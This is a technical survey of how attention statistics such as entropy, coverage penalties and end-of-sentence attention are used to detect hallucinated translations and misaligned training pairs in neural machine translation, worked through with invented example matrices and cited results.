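# Detecting hallucinated and misaligned translations from attention statistics

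## The attention matrix and the two kinds of error it is used to find

A neural machine translation network learns from a large collection of sentence pairs, each consisting of a source sentence and its translation. A trained network sometimes hallucinates, meaning that it writes a fluent sentence that has little or nothing to do with the source. The training collections, often harvested from the web, also contain many pairs whose sentences do not match. For each word it writes, the usual kind of translation network computes a set of attention weights over the words of the source sentence, and researchers have tried to detect both kinds of error by looking for odd patterns in these weights. The approach appeals mostly for practical reasons, because the network computes the weights anyway, so reading them takes very little extra computation, and no correct translation is needed for comparison.

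### From a sentence to a matrix

These networks have two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the whole source sentence and turns each token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The sentence ends with a special end-of-sentence token (EOS), which also gets its own vector. The decoder then generates the translation one token at a time. At each step it uses the encoder's vectors and the tokens generated so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then adds a likely one to the output. Most of the work on attention-based detection uses the Transformer, a version of this design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

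Cross-attention is the part of the model through which the decoder draws on the source sentence. A decoder layer turns its current state into a query vector q. Each source token supplies two further vectors, a key k and a value v, both computed from the encoder's output. The layer takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension d, and applies the softmax function, which makes all the scores positive and scales them to sum to 1:

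αₜⱼ = exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d)

Here αₜⱼ is the weight on source token j at the step that produces target token t. Suppose there are five source tokens, one with a score of 2.77 and four with a score of 0. The exponentials are about 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 20, so the weights are 0.80 for the first token and 0.05 for each of the others. The layer then multiplies each value vector by its weight and passes on the sum. A source token's contribution therefore also depends on the size of its value vector, which the weights don't show.

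The model of Vaswani and colleagues repeats this calculation in each of its six decoder layers, with eight "heads" per layer. Each head is a separate copy of the calculation with its own learned queries, keys and values. This gives 48 sets of weights for every token of the translation, but a detector needs only one. Most detectors take the last decoder layer and average its heads. Stacking these averages, with one row per target token and one column per source token, gives the attention matrix. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) defines it as an m-by-n table for a translation of m tokens and a source of n. Each row still sums to 1 because it is an average of rows that do.

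Researchers use the last layer largely because earlier work did. Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux (2019), in *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task*, plotted the last layer's attention, averaged over all heads, for a hallucinating model. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, also used the last layer, and Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues cite precedent as their reason for doing the same. The choice probably also owes something to the toolkit fairseq, which all three teams used and whose decoder returns the average over all heads of the last layer by default (Facebook, *Source code for fairseq.models.transformer.transformer_decoder*).

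The last layer is a poor choice for finding which source word goes with which target word. Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, linked each target word to the source word with the most weight and compared these links with ones drawn by hand. For German to English, the error rate was 32.6% in the fifth of six layers and 56.3% in the sixth. Alignments also got worse in the last layer for Romanian–English and English–French. The toolkit Eole accordingly reads its word alignments from the second-to-last layer, according to Eole NLP's *Can I get word alignments while translating?* The last layer may still suit detection, because a detector needs only a visible difference between bad translations and good ones, not correct word links. But using that layer is a convention, and a statistic taken from another layer could well behave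 differently.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination, as the term is used here, is a translation whose content is detached from the source, in full, in large part, or through runaway repetition. The three types come from Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, who refined an earlier division by Raunak and colleagues into detached and oscillatory outputs. Their examples are real outputs of a German–English model:

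- **Fully detached.** The source invites guests to move into their rooms, open the windows on the view, breathe deeply and marvel. The model wrote: "The staff were very friendly and helpful."
- **Strongly detached.** The source complains that bus and underground tickets cost too much, above all in Stockholm. The model wrote that the hotel is in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station. Only the city survives.
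- **Oscillatory.** The source explains when one speaks of an aporia. The model wrote: "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

The first two sound like hotel reviews because fully detached outputs tend to be stock phrases from the training data. Of the 44 distinct fully detached outputs that Guerreiro and colleagues found, only four copied a training sentence exactly, while the rest contained long stretches that occur often in the training data. Strong detachment has the least clear boundary of the three types. Professional translators labelling the same outputs agreed almost perfectly on the other two types and much less on this one.

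Many bad translations are not hallucinations. An omission (or undergeneration) leaves out part of the source but may translate the rest well. A wrong name or date can be disastrous for the user, but it is still an attempt to translate something in the source. To distinguish hallucinated words from mistranslated ones, *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) asked annotators whether any source word belonged to the same category of meaning as the doubtful word, whether the two were semantically connected, and whether they could think of a reasonable theory of how one led to the other. If all three answers were no, the word was a hallucination.

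One of their examples illustrates the test. An English sentence credits a player with two goals and two assists in Washington's win over the Atlanta Thrashers. The Chinese output says he received two awards in a match in Atlanta, then adds that he did not receive any awards. The annotators marked only the added clause as hallucinated. The "awards" in the first half are a bad translation of goals and assists, but they can be traced to the source. In the most severe cases, hallucination and omission overlap, because a translation that contains nothing from the source has also omitted all of it. Most of the full hallucinations in HalOmi are also labelled as full omissions.

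Later papers use the same terms more broadly. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, apply "strongly detached" to Sinhala–English sentences in which they have changed one name or number, which the 2022 scheme would class as ordinary errors. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, study translation by large language models and add a "minimally detached" class for outputs with a couple of plausible extra words. In their example, "its" missile programme in the English source becomes North Korea's in the Dutch output. Detection rates are hard to compare across papers with such different targets, because a method that detects unrelated output, such as a hotel review, may be unable to detect a single inserted name.

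### Misaligned pairs and forced decoding

The other kind of error is a misaligned pair in the training data, meaning two sentences that are paired but are not translations of each other. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, trace such pairs to software that matches the wrong documents or sentences, or forces a match between texts that were never parallel. They read 200 German–English pairs from the raw version of ParaCrawl, a web corpus, and judged 41% misaligned and 23% acceptable. The rest were in the wrong language, untranslated, very short or not language at all.

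The sentences in a misaligned pair can still be partly related. *How to Learn in a Noisy World?*, a 2024 paper on noisy training data, describes a way to build such pairs artificially by choosing a wrong target that shares words with the right one, has a similar length and conveys part of the source's meaning. These pairs are harder to spot than pairs of unrelated sentences.

Mismatched sentence pairs in the training data can have little effect on a translation system's average quality, but there is good evidence that they cause some rare, severe errors. Khayrallah and Koehn shuffled one side of a clean corpus and added the result to the original training data. Even when the shuffled pairs were as numerous as the clean ones, the neural system's score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, fell only from 27.2 to 25.3. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 invalid pairs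 to a corpus of 160,000 good ones, in several patterns. In one pattern, 21 source sentences each appeared a thousand times, each time with a different unrelated target. Given a plain German sentence about an unpleasant situation, the resulting model kept repeating phrases like "has been in the past". In another pattern, 21 mismatched pairs each appeared a thousand times unchanged, and that model translated the same German sentence as "that is what she said". Bérard and colleagues encountered the problem without adding bad pairs deliberately. Their French–English system translated a remark about having found a champion as "I've never seen videos that SEXY !!!", and they traced its recurring phrases of this sort to one web-crawled part of the training data.

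Getting an attention matrix for a training pair requires forced decoding, also known as teacher forcing, in which the model processes the existing target sentence instead of generating its own. At each step, the model receives the target tokens up to that point and computes its attention weights and the probability of the next target token. Bérard and colleagues trained a first model on unfiltered data, ran it this way over the suspect part of the corpus, and computed statistics of the attention matrices to discard bad pairs.

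In a standard decoder, the weights in a row depend on the source and the earlier target tokens, because the model has not yet seen the row's own token. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, point out that the given word may differ from the one the model would have predicted, so the weights may belong to a different word. In a good pair, the given and predicted words mostly match or have similar meanings. In a misaligned pair, the first row is the same as for a correct translation, because the model has not yet seen any of the target, and the mismatch can show only from the second row on.

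### Two jobs, and how to score them

Cleaning training data and flagging live output use the same statistics under different conditions. Someone cleaning a corpus has both the source sentence and its translation, has time, and can usually discard some good pairs without much harm. Someone flagging live output has only the source and the model's output, with no reference translation, and has to decide before the user reads it. In both cases, the detector computes a score for each pair and flags or discards the pair if the score is beyond a set threshold.

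Comparisons of detectors often use three measures. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that is not a hallucination. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. The false positive rate at 90% recall is the share of non-hallucinated translations that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 90% of the hallucinations. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad.

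Precision, unlike the other two measures, depends heavily on how common the fault is, so a statistic that works well for cleaning a corpus can be close to useless for flagging hallucinations in live translation. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad items and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On a corpus like raw ParaCrawl, where 41% of pairs are misaligned, about 86% of the pairs it discards are misaligned. For live translation within a model's usual subject matter, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins cite earlier estimates that between 0.2% and 2% of outputs are hallucinations. At a rate of 1%, only about 8% of the outputs the same detector flags are hallucinations.

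### Three matrices to work with

Three small invented matrices illustrate the statistics. In each, the source is the German sentence *Die Katze schläft heute* ("The cat sleeps today") plus EOS, and the translation has four words. For simplicity, the tables omit the row for the translation's own EOS.

Matrix A belongs to a good translation. Each row gives 0.80 to its own source word and 0.05 to every other token.

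| A | Die | Katze | schläft | heute | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| cat | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| sleeps | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| today | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Matrix B comes from a fully detached hallucination. Nearly all the attention weight is on EOS, the pattern that Bérard and colleagues saw in their hallucinating model.

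| B | Die | Katze | schläft | heute | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.90 |
| staff | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.90 |
| were | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.90 |
| friendly | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.90 |

Matrix C belongs to the same good translation as A, written by a different model.

| C | Die | Katze | schläft | heute | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
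| The | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| cat | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| sleeps | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| today | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.83 |

The model behind C has an attention sink, a token that regularly receives much attention but passes on little information. The numbers in C are exaggerated, but real models do have sinks. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that in their German–English model, the value vector of EOS had a length close to zero in every head, so weight on EOS added almost nothing to the sum the decoder received. When they trained five models from different random starts, one used the final full stop as its sink instead.

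When a matrix has a sink, the useful information is in how the remaining weight is distributed. Without the EOS column, a row of C gives 82% of the remaining weight to the right word, almost the same as the 84% in A, while a row of B spreads it evenly, with 25% on each word. In the EOS column, however, B and C differ by only 0.07.

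## Entropy and coverage: how widely attention is spread

A row of the attention matrix can put nearly all its weight on one source token or scatter it over the whole sentence. Attention entropy turns this difference into a number. For target token t it is

Hₜ = −Σⱼ αₜⱼ log αₜⱼ

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one source token has all the attention weight, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when all n source tokens have equal weight. For five tokens, the maximum is 1.61 nats. Because the maximum grows with length, a long sentence can have higher entropy than a short one even if both translations are equally good.

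A detector needs one number for the whole matrix. The usual choice, which *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) also makes, is to average the entropies of the m rows:

average row entropy = (1/m) Σₜ Hₜ

The alternative is to average the rows first, which gives each source token j a mean weight ᾱⱼ = (1/m) Σₜ αₜⱼ, and then take the entropy of the result:

entropy of the averaged attention = −Σⱼ ᾱⱼ log ᾱⱼ

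In a good and fairly literal translation, these two numbers are far apart. Each row is narrow, so the average row entropy is low, but different rows peak at different source words, so the averaged attention covers the whole sentence and has high entropy. The entropy of the averaged attention can never be lower than the average row entropy, and the two are equal only if all rows are identical. The gap between them therefore measures how much the attention moves from one target word to the next. The three invented matrices from the previous section give these values:

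| Matrix | Average row entropy | Entropy of the averaged attention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good translation) | 0.78 | 1.52 | 0.74 |
| B (detached hallucination) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 |
| C (good translation, model with a sink) | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

If low entropy is taken to indicate a good translation, average row entropy wrongly rates the hallucinated sentence about friendly staff as the best of the three. The entropy of the averaged attention easily separates A from B, but it places C, a good translation, much closer to the hallucination than to the other good translation.

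Most of the problem comes from the EOS column. Removing it and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 gives average row entropies of 0.61 for A, 1.39 for B and 0.66 for C. B now has the maximum possible entropy for four words, and the two good translations, A and C, have nearly equal entropy. The same hallucination can therefore have unusually low or unusually high entropy, depending on whether the calculation includes the EOS column.

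*Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) applies this kind of correction to a real model and computes entropy over content tokens only. The paper also compares attention under forced decoding with attention when the model generates freely. The measured difference more than doubled after the correction, to an average of 23.9%. An entropy threshold set by forced decoding on a corpus may therefore not work as well on live output.

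### Coverage and absentmindedness

The coverage of a source token is the sum of its column, Σₜ αₜⱼ, or the total attention it receives over the whole translation. If every source word corresponds to exactly one target word, every coverage is close to 1. Google's 2016 translation system already had a coverage penalty, which lowered the score of a candidate translation when some source words had a coverage below 1. Rikters and Fishel (2017), in *Confidence through Attention*, wanted to penalise too much attention as well, and defined the coverage deviation penalty:

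CDP = −(1/n) Σⱼ log(1 + (1 − Σₜ αₜⱼ)²)

Before averaging, a token with a coverage of 1 contributes 0, a token that receives no attention contributes −0.69, and a token with a coverage of 2.5 contributes −1.18.

CDP is −0.10 for matrix A, −0.88 for B and −0.79 for C. In A, nearly the whole penalty comes from EOS, which has a coverage of 0.2. In B, each word has a coverage of 0.1 and EOS has 3.6. In C, each word has 0.17 and EOS has 3.32. CDP therefore penalises C, a good translation whose model uses EOS as an attention sink, almost as heavily as B, the hallucination.

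The other half of the method is the absentmindedness penalty, which is meant to lower the score when attention is scattered. Its printed formula has a minus sign in front of the sum of α log α. This makes it equal to the average row entropy, a positive number, and adding it to the score would reward scattered attention. But all the example values in the paper are negative. Rikters and Fishel also want a penalty that is 1 at the lowest entropy and falls towards 0, on a logarithmic scale, which fits the negative of the entropy. The sign they actually use must therefore be

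AP_out = (1/m) Σₜ Σⱼ αₜⱼ log αₜⱼ = −(average row entropy)

A counterpart, AP_in, does the same for the columns. It rescales each column to sum to 1, takes the negative entropy, and averages over the source tokens. The confidence score is CDP + AP_out + AP_in, and values closer to zero are better. For the invented matrices (with the totals computed before rounding):

| Matrix | CDP | AP_out | AP_in | Confidence |
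|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −1.64 |
| B | −0.88 | −0.46 | −1.39 | −2.73 |
| C | −0.79 | −0.57 | −0.81 | −2.16 |

AP_in does best here. Rescaling each column removes the effect of its total weight, so a sink is only one uninformative column out of five. In C, each German word still has most of its remaining attention in the row of its own English word, whereas no source word in B has any such preference. Rikters and Fishel did not test AP_in as a filter by itself but list this as future work.

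Their real examples show a different kind of failure from B. A Latvian report of 71 traffic accidents was translated as a sentence about the EU's "European Year of Intercultural Dialogue", with an AP_out of −2.81 and a total of −5.85. A good translation of a sentence about a man with a broad heart had an AP_out of −1.08 and a total of −2.02. In this pair, the hallucination's attention rows are more scattered than the good translation's.

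### Weak agreement with people, better training data

Rikters and Fishel worked with recurrent networks, the design that the Transformer replaced. These networks have only one set of attention weights per target word. To check the score, they translated 200 sentences in each direction between English and Latvian with two systems and asked native Latvian speakers to rate both translations. They then computed a Kendall correlation, τ, over the pairs that people had rated differently. τ is the number of pairs where the translation people rated higher also had the better score, minus the number where it had the worse score, divided by the total number of pairs.

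The confidence score had a τ of 0.086 from English to Latvian and −0.153 from Latvian to English. The individual components ranged from −0.200 to 0.123. AP_out produced both extremes, which correspond to agreeing with people on 40% and 56% of the pairs. With at most 200 pairs, chance alone can easily produce a τ anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.14. So there is no good evidence that the confidence score tracked quality from English to Latvian, and some evidence that it tended to be higher for worse translations from Latvian to English.

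The same score did better as a filter for back-translated data. Back-translation takes real sentences in the language a system is supposed to write, translates them by machine into the language it is supposed to read, and adds the resulting pairs to the training data. Rikters and Fishel back-translated about six million news sentences for each language, then kept the half with the better confidence scores. The table compares BLEU after training with all of the synthetic data and with the better half:

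| System trained | 200 development sentences | Full test set |
|---|---|---|
| Latvian to English | 9.01 → 11.23 | 13.81 → 14.83 |
| English to Latvian | 9.42 → 8.99 | 13.50 → 12.76 |
| English to German | 28.97 → 30.19 | 22.68 → 23.16 |
| German to English | 34.82 → 35.19 | 29.35 → 29.47 |

The 2.22-point gain reported in the abstract is the largest of the eight differences, and it comes from only 200 sentences. On the full test set, the same system gained 1.02 points. Filtering made the English-to-Latvian system worse.

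The score can be useful for filtering despite its weak correlation with human judgements. The human comparison used it to choose between two translations of the same sentence, which were often similar in quality. Filtering only required ranking millions of translations of different sentences well enough to put many of the worst in the discarded half. A score that separates out very bad translations but is otherwise close to random could help with this even if it failed at the comparison.

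The direction of the data also matters. The Latvian-to-English system improved after learning from Latvian text produced by an English-to-Latvian system, and the score agreed slightly with human judgments in that direction. The English-to-Latvian system got worse after learning from Latvian-to-English translations, where the score disagreed with human judgments. Rikters and Fishel found no clear reason for the difference, but they suspected it was related to how well the score agreed with human judgments.

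However, Rikters and Fishel did not train a control system on a randomly chosen half of the synthetic data. They cite earlier work in which doubling the amount of back-translated text lowered the results, so part of the gain may come from using less of it. They also compared their filter with one based on a language model, which keeps the sentences that look most like normal text. On the test sets, the attention filter did better for Latvian to English and slightly better for German to English, but worse in the other two directions.

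Another experiment used the score to choose between the two systems' translations of each sentence. From English to Latvian, where the systems were about equally good, this raised BLEU from 13.80 for the better system to 14.79. From English to German, where one system was clearly better, the weaker system's output scored better too often, and BLEU fell from 22.35 to 20.19. A bad model's attention can score very well, so these scores are best compared within one model.

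### Why free translations score badly

All three components assume something close to word-for-word translation. German *übermorgen* is "the day after tomorrow" in English. If all four English words attend only to it, its coverage is 4 and its contribution to CDP before averaging is −2.30. If they ignored it completely, the contribution would be only −0.69. Rikters and Fishel note that an expected number of target words for each source token could replace the target of 1, but they did not try it. Similarly, a function word that the target grammar requires, or a phrase that translates an idiom as a whole, often has no single source word to attend to, so its attention is spread out and its entropy is high even when the translation is right.

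The paper's example of an unfairly penalised translation is less convincing. The source is about a 28-year-old chef, new to San Francisco, whose body was found in the stairwell of a shopping mall. The system wrote that a "28-year-old old man" who had recently moved to San Francisco had died this week. Annotators rated this translation highly, but its total score was low (−3.45). However, it omits the chef, the stairwell and the mall, and a coverage penalty should detect low coverage of those words. The annotators may have rated it highly only because the one other translation they compared it with was worse.

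### Low entropy as a symptom of hallucination

The idea that low entropy indicates hallucination goes back mainly to *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* by Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), which later work cites as Lee et al. They inserted a random token into the source sentence to provoke hallucinations and looked for cases where the translation changed completely. In networks that hallucinated, they found characteristic signs in the attention matrix. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), the statistic was the entropy of the averaged attention. Attention ranged over the whole input during a correct translation but tended to stay on one point during a hallucination, as in the contrast between matrices A and B. Bérard and colleagues, whose corpus filter also used entropy, saw the same pattern in their Transformer.

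Raunak and colleagues later found low entropy in sentences that the model translated correctly. They trained ten models on different random subsets of a German–English corpus and looked for pairs that a model translated well only if it had trained on them, which suggests that it had memorised them. The attention entropy was 1.85 for the 100 most memorised pairs and 2.70 for 100 random ones. When they added a common word to the start of each source sentence, 42 of the memorised sentences led to hallucinations, compared with 2 of the random ones. Low entropy may therefore indicate that the model has memorised a sentence, which is a risk factor for hallucination but can occur with a correct translation.

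The most direct evidence that hallucinations don't always narrow attention comes from Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They misspelled words, changed capital letters or inserted tokens in English sentences, and collected 2,200 cases where a Transformer's Chinese translation turned into a hallucination. They then measured how the share of source tokens receiving more than a certain amount of attention differed from that in the original translation. The share fell by 1.03 standard deviations in hallucinations with repetitive loops and rose by 0.51 in fluent ones. Xu and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the largest difference, so the sizes are probably overstated, but the opposite signs are hard to dismiss. A detector that flags only narrow attention would tend to miss fluent hallucinations,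 which are the most likely to fool a reader.

Both patterns have plausible explanations. Entropy can be low because attention collapses onto one token, such as EOS, a full stop or an inserted word, and stays there while the decoder continues from its own earlier output. Entropy may be high, as in the Latvian traffic report, because the decoder is writing something with no counterpart in the source. No key then matches its query much better than the others, so the softmax spreads the weight.

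Recent work partly supports the older finding. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) measured attention separately in each decoder layer and found it more concentrated in hallucinated translations, with a mean of 0.296 against 0.249 for correct ones. The attention also moved less from one target word to the next (0.082 against 0.124). Xu and colleagues had found less movement only in repetitive hallucinations, while in fluent ones the attention moved more than in the original translations. The two results may differ because the mix of hallucinations was different or because Xu and colleagues averaged the attention heads. Neither result justifies using a one-sided entropy threshold on a new model without checking it first.

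### Entropy as a measure of confidence and quality

Entropy is also a general sign of model uncertainty. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (Kumar and Sarawagi, 2019) studied whether translation models are as accurate as their probabilities imply. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the words given a probability of 0.8 are correct. Five of the six models studied were overconfident. Among the words to which an English–Vietnamese model gave its highest probabilities, the average probability was 0.98 and the accuracy was 0.82.

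Kumar and Sarawagi suspected that attention was partly responsible for the miscalibration. The decoder receives only the weighted sum of the source vectors, which doesn't directly show whether the weights were concentrated or scattered, so its output probabilities may not reflect that uncertainty. They ran the models with forced decoding and split the predictions at an attention entropy of 1.0. For most models, calibration error was higher in the high-entropy group, for example 13.0% against 9.0% for English–Vietnamese. One German–English model showed the reverse across all predictions (2.3% against 3.8%) and fitted the pattern only among predictions with a probability of at least 0.8. They excluded the Transformer from this test because it was unclear how to define attention entropy for a model with many heads.

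They then trained a small correction that adjusts each probability using attention entropy, the token's original log-probability, and the share of source tokens that have received enough attention so far. The correction lowers the probability of ending the translation while much of the source still lacks attention. It cut the English–Vietnamese calibration error from 9.8% to 3.5%. A standard correction with one fixed parameter and no attention statistics reached 3.8%, so entropy and coverage contributed little to that improvement. They seem more useful for translation quality, since the attention-based correction raised BLEU by up to 0.4 points, while the fixed one mostly lowered it slightly.

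Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, took on the problem of many heads. They translated Wikipedia sentences with Transformers for six language pairs, and professional translators rated each translation from 0 to 100. The researchers computed the average row entropy for every head in every layer, then tried the average over all of them, the minimum, and the single head that correlated best with the ratings. For comparison, they used Seq-Logprob, the model's average log-probability per token for its own translation. In the table of correlations, positive values mean that lower entropy, or higher probability, went with better translations:

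| Language pair | Entropy, average | Entropy, minimum | Entropy, best head | Seq-Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala–English | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Nepali–English | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Estonian–English | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Romanian–English | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| English–German | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| English–Chinese | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

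Entropy carries some information about quality, but Seq-Logprob, which takes equally little computation, predicts quality better in almost every case. The exception is English–German, where the best head's entropy did better, but nearly all the translations were good, so no method had much difference in quality to detect. Finding the best head also requires human ratings, which removes the main advantage of an unsupervised method, and choosing among dozens of heads risks overfitting. Fomicheva and colleagues attribute the weak results to the same basic problem that arises with free translations, which is that words in different languages do not match one to one, so scattered attention can accompany a good translation. Heads also serve different functions, so averaging over them mixes useful signals with irrelevant ones.

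Newer results are broadly similar. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation Through the Lens of Annotators* (2025) used attention entropy to find individual wrong words, taking either the mean or the maximum over all heads and layers. Both did worse than the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next word. But the paper pooled attention to the source with attention to earlier target words, so its results don't show how well cross-attention entropy works on its own.

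*Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models and Transformer-Based Machine Translation for English-Tamil* (2026) is more favourable to entropy. Datasets with lower attention entropy had higher BLEU and chrF, a score based on matching strings of characters. On WikiMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs mined from Wikipedia, BLEU was suspiciously high relative to chrF, and the high entropy suggested that BLEU was the misleading score. But the paper compares whole datasets, which can differ in subject and sentence length as well as in alignment, and length alone changes entropy. The results support using entropy as a rough check on a corpus, but provide little evidence on whether it can identify the bad pairs within one.

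## Attention on the end-of-sentence token

The EOS column caused most of the trouble for entropy and coverage. It is also the basis of a simpler statistic, Attn-to-EOS, the share of all attention that goes to the source EOS token. Because every row sums to 1, this is just the average of the EOS column:

Attn-to-EOS = (1/m) Σₜ αₜ,EOS

Attention on the end-of-sentence token is 0.05 for matrix A, 0.90 for B and 0.83 for C. A threshold low enough to catch B, the hallucination, with any real margin also flags C, a good translation.

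The reasoning behind the statistic is that EOS only marks where the source sentence ends, so a decoder that puts nearly all its attention there receives almost no information about the source. It must then be continuing from the target words it has generated so far, and the result could easily be a fluent sentence about something else. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins used this idea to score each translation, but professional translators found that almost all the outputs it flagged were correct.

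Fairly good evidence supports the premise that EOS carries little information. Ferrando and Costa-jussà compared the encoder's vectors in a German–English Transformer and found that those for EOS and the final punctuation mark pointed away from the vectors of all the other tokens. They conjecture that these two tokens encode very little about the sentence. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes a more direct test, in which the decoder received only the encoder's last state instead of the usual weighted sum. The model still ended its sentences correctly in 99% of cases, but it produced only 18% of the occurrences of "is" that it had generated with the weighted sum.

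The weak step is the next one, from a lack of source information to a hallucination. A translator who has written "ladies and" doesn't need to look at the source to write "gentlemen", and neither does a decoder. An older design left no room for this. *Neural Machine Translation with Key-Value Memory-Augmented Attention* (2018) added a penalty during training:

penalty = Σₜ₍ₜ<ₘ₎ αₜ,EOS + (1 − αₘ,EOS)

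Here m is the step that ends the translation. The penalty is lowest when the decoder ignores the source EOS until the last step and then attends only to it. The invented matrices omit the last step, and without it the penalty is 0.20 for A, 3.60 for B and 3.32 for C. Even the special treatment of the last step is doubtful, because the 2019 study found that ending a sentence depended on hidden units that track the length of the translation, and that attention could not reliably explain the ending.

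### How attention can do nothing

A cross-attention layer adds its weighted sum of value vectors to the decoder's current state, which already contains information about the prefix. When the prefix is enough to determine the next word, the best vector to add may be close to zero. The softmax weights can't all be zero because they must sum to 1, but the layer can still output almost nothing if it puts most of the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. EOS is convenient for this because it is in every source sentence and has no content that its value vector needs to carry.

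Suppose that in matrix C each German word has a value vector of length 1 and EOS has one of length 0.02. In the row for "cat", EOS contributes 0.83 × 0.02, or about 0.017, while *Katze* contributes 0.14 × 1, or 0.14. *Katze* has about a sixth of the weight of EOS but contributes more than eight times as much to the sum.

This explanation, known as the "no-op" (no operation), comes from work on BERT, a Transformer that reads text but does not translate. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to a separator token that appears twice in each input. If all tokens had received equal attention, its share would have been about 1/64. The separators seemed unlikely to be collecting a summary of the text for other tokens to read, because they attended almost entirely to themselves and each other. One head, which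 usually linked direct objects to their verbs, attended to the separator when the current word was not a noun. From layer 5 on, changing the attention to the separator would have had very little effect on BERT's output.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, then multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. They found that the separator contributed little despite its large weights, because its vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger. The rank correlation was −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words. This pattern may reinforce itself during training. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a feedback loop in which high attention shrinks a token's value vector, and the smaller vector attracts more attention.

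*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) adds a mathematical reason to expect sinks. It considers a task in which a layer must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. To solve this task almost perfectly, a single softmax layer must put nearly all its weight on a fixed, contentless token whenever there is no trigger. If it put substantial weight on ordinary tokens instead, their value vectors would have to be close to zero, leaving nothing to average at the trigger. A variant whose weights don't have to sum to 1 can solve the same task without a sink. The proof concerns attention within one sequence and doesn't directly cover cross-attention, but cross-attention weights must also sum to 1.

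However, a large weight on one token does not prove a no-op. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) describes two kinds of sink in image models that look identical in the attention matrix. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length and added almost nothing. Others had vectors of normal length and passed the same information to many positions. It is therefore worth measuring the value vectors before dismissing EOS attention in a new translation model as harmless.

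### Which words trigger it

Ferrando and Costa-jussà did measure them, which is how they found the near-zero EOS vectors described earlier. They also examined when the decoder used its sink. For words of different types, they counted how often EOS and the final punctuation mark received more than half of the attention:

| Type of target word | Share with most attention on EOS or final punctuation |
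|---|---|
| Adpositions (such as "by" and "for") | 49.1% |
| Particles | 33.9% |
| Subordinating conjunctions | 30.7% |
| Nouns | 24.0% |
| Verbs | 12.4% |
| Determiners (such as "the") | 9.4% |
| Numbers | 6.8% |
| Auxiliary verbs | 4.5% |

The pattern mostly fits the no-op explanation. After "begin", the word "by" is easy to predict from the prefix, while a number nearly always has to come from the source. Determiners and auxiliaries rank near the bottom, so the pattern isn't a simple division between grammatical words and content words. Nouns may rank fairly high partly because the model splits rare words into pieces. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the last pieces of a split word often attended to the sink, presumably because the earlier pieces had already made them predictable.

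To check what the predictions depended on, they added a little random noise to either the source words or the prefix and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. In their main example, "gentlemen" depended heavily on the prefix, and the cross-attention layer added only a short vector at that step. Relying on the prefix, which is supposed to reveal a hallucination, is therefore also a normal part of writing a correct sentence.

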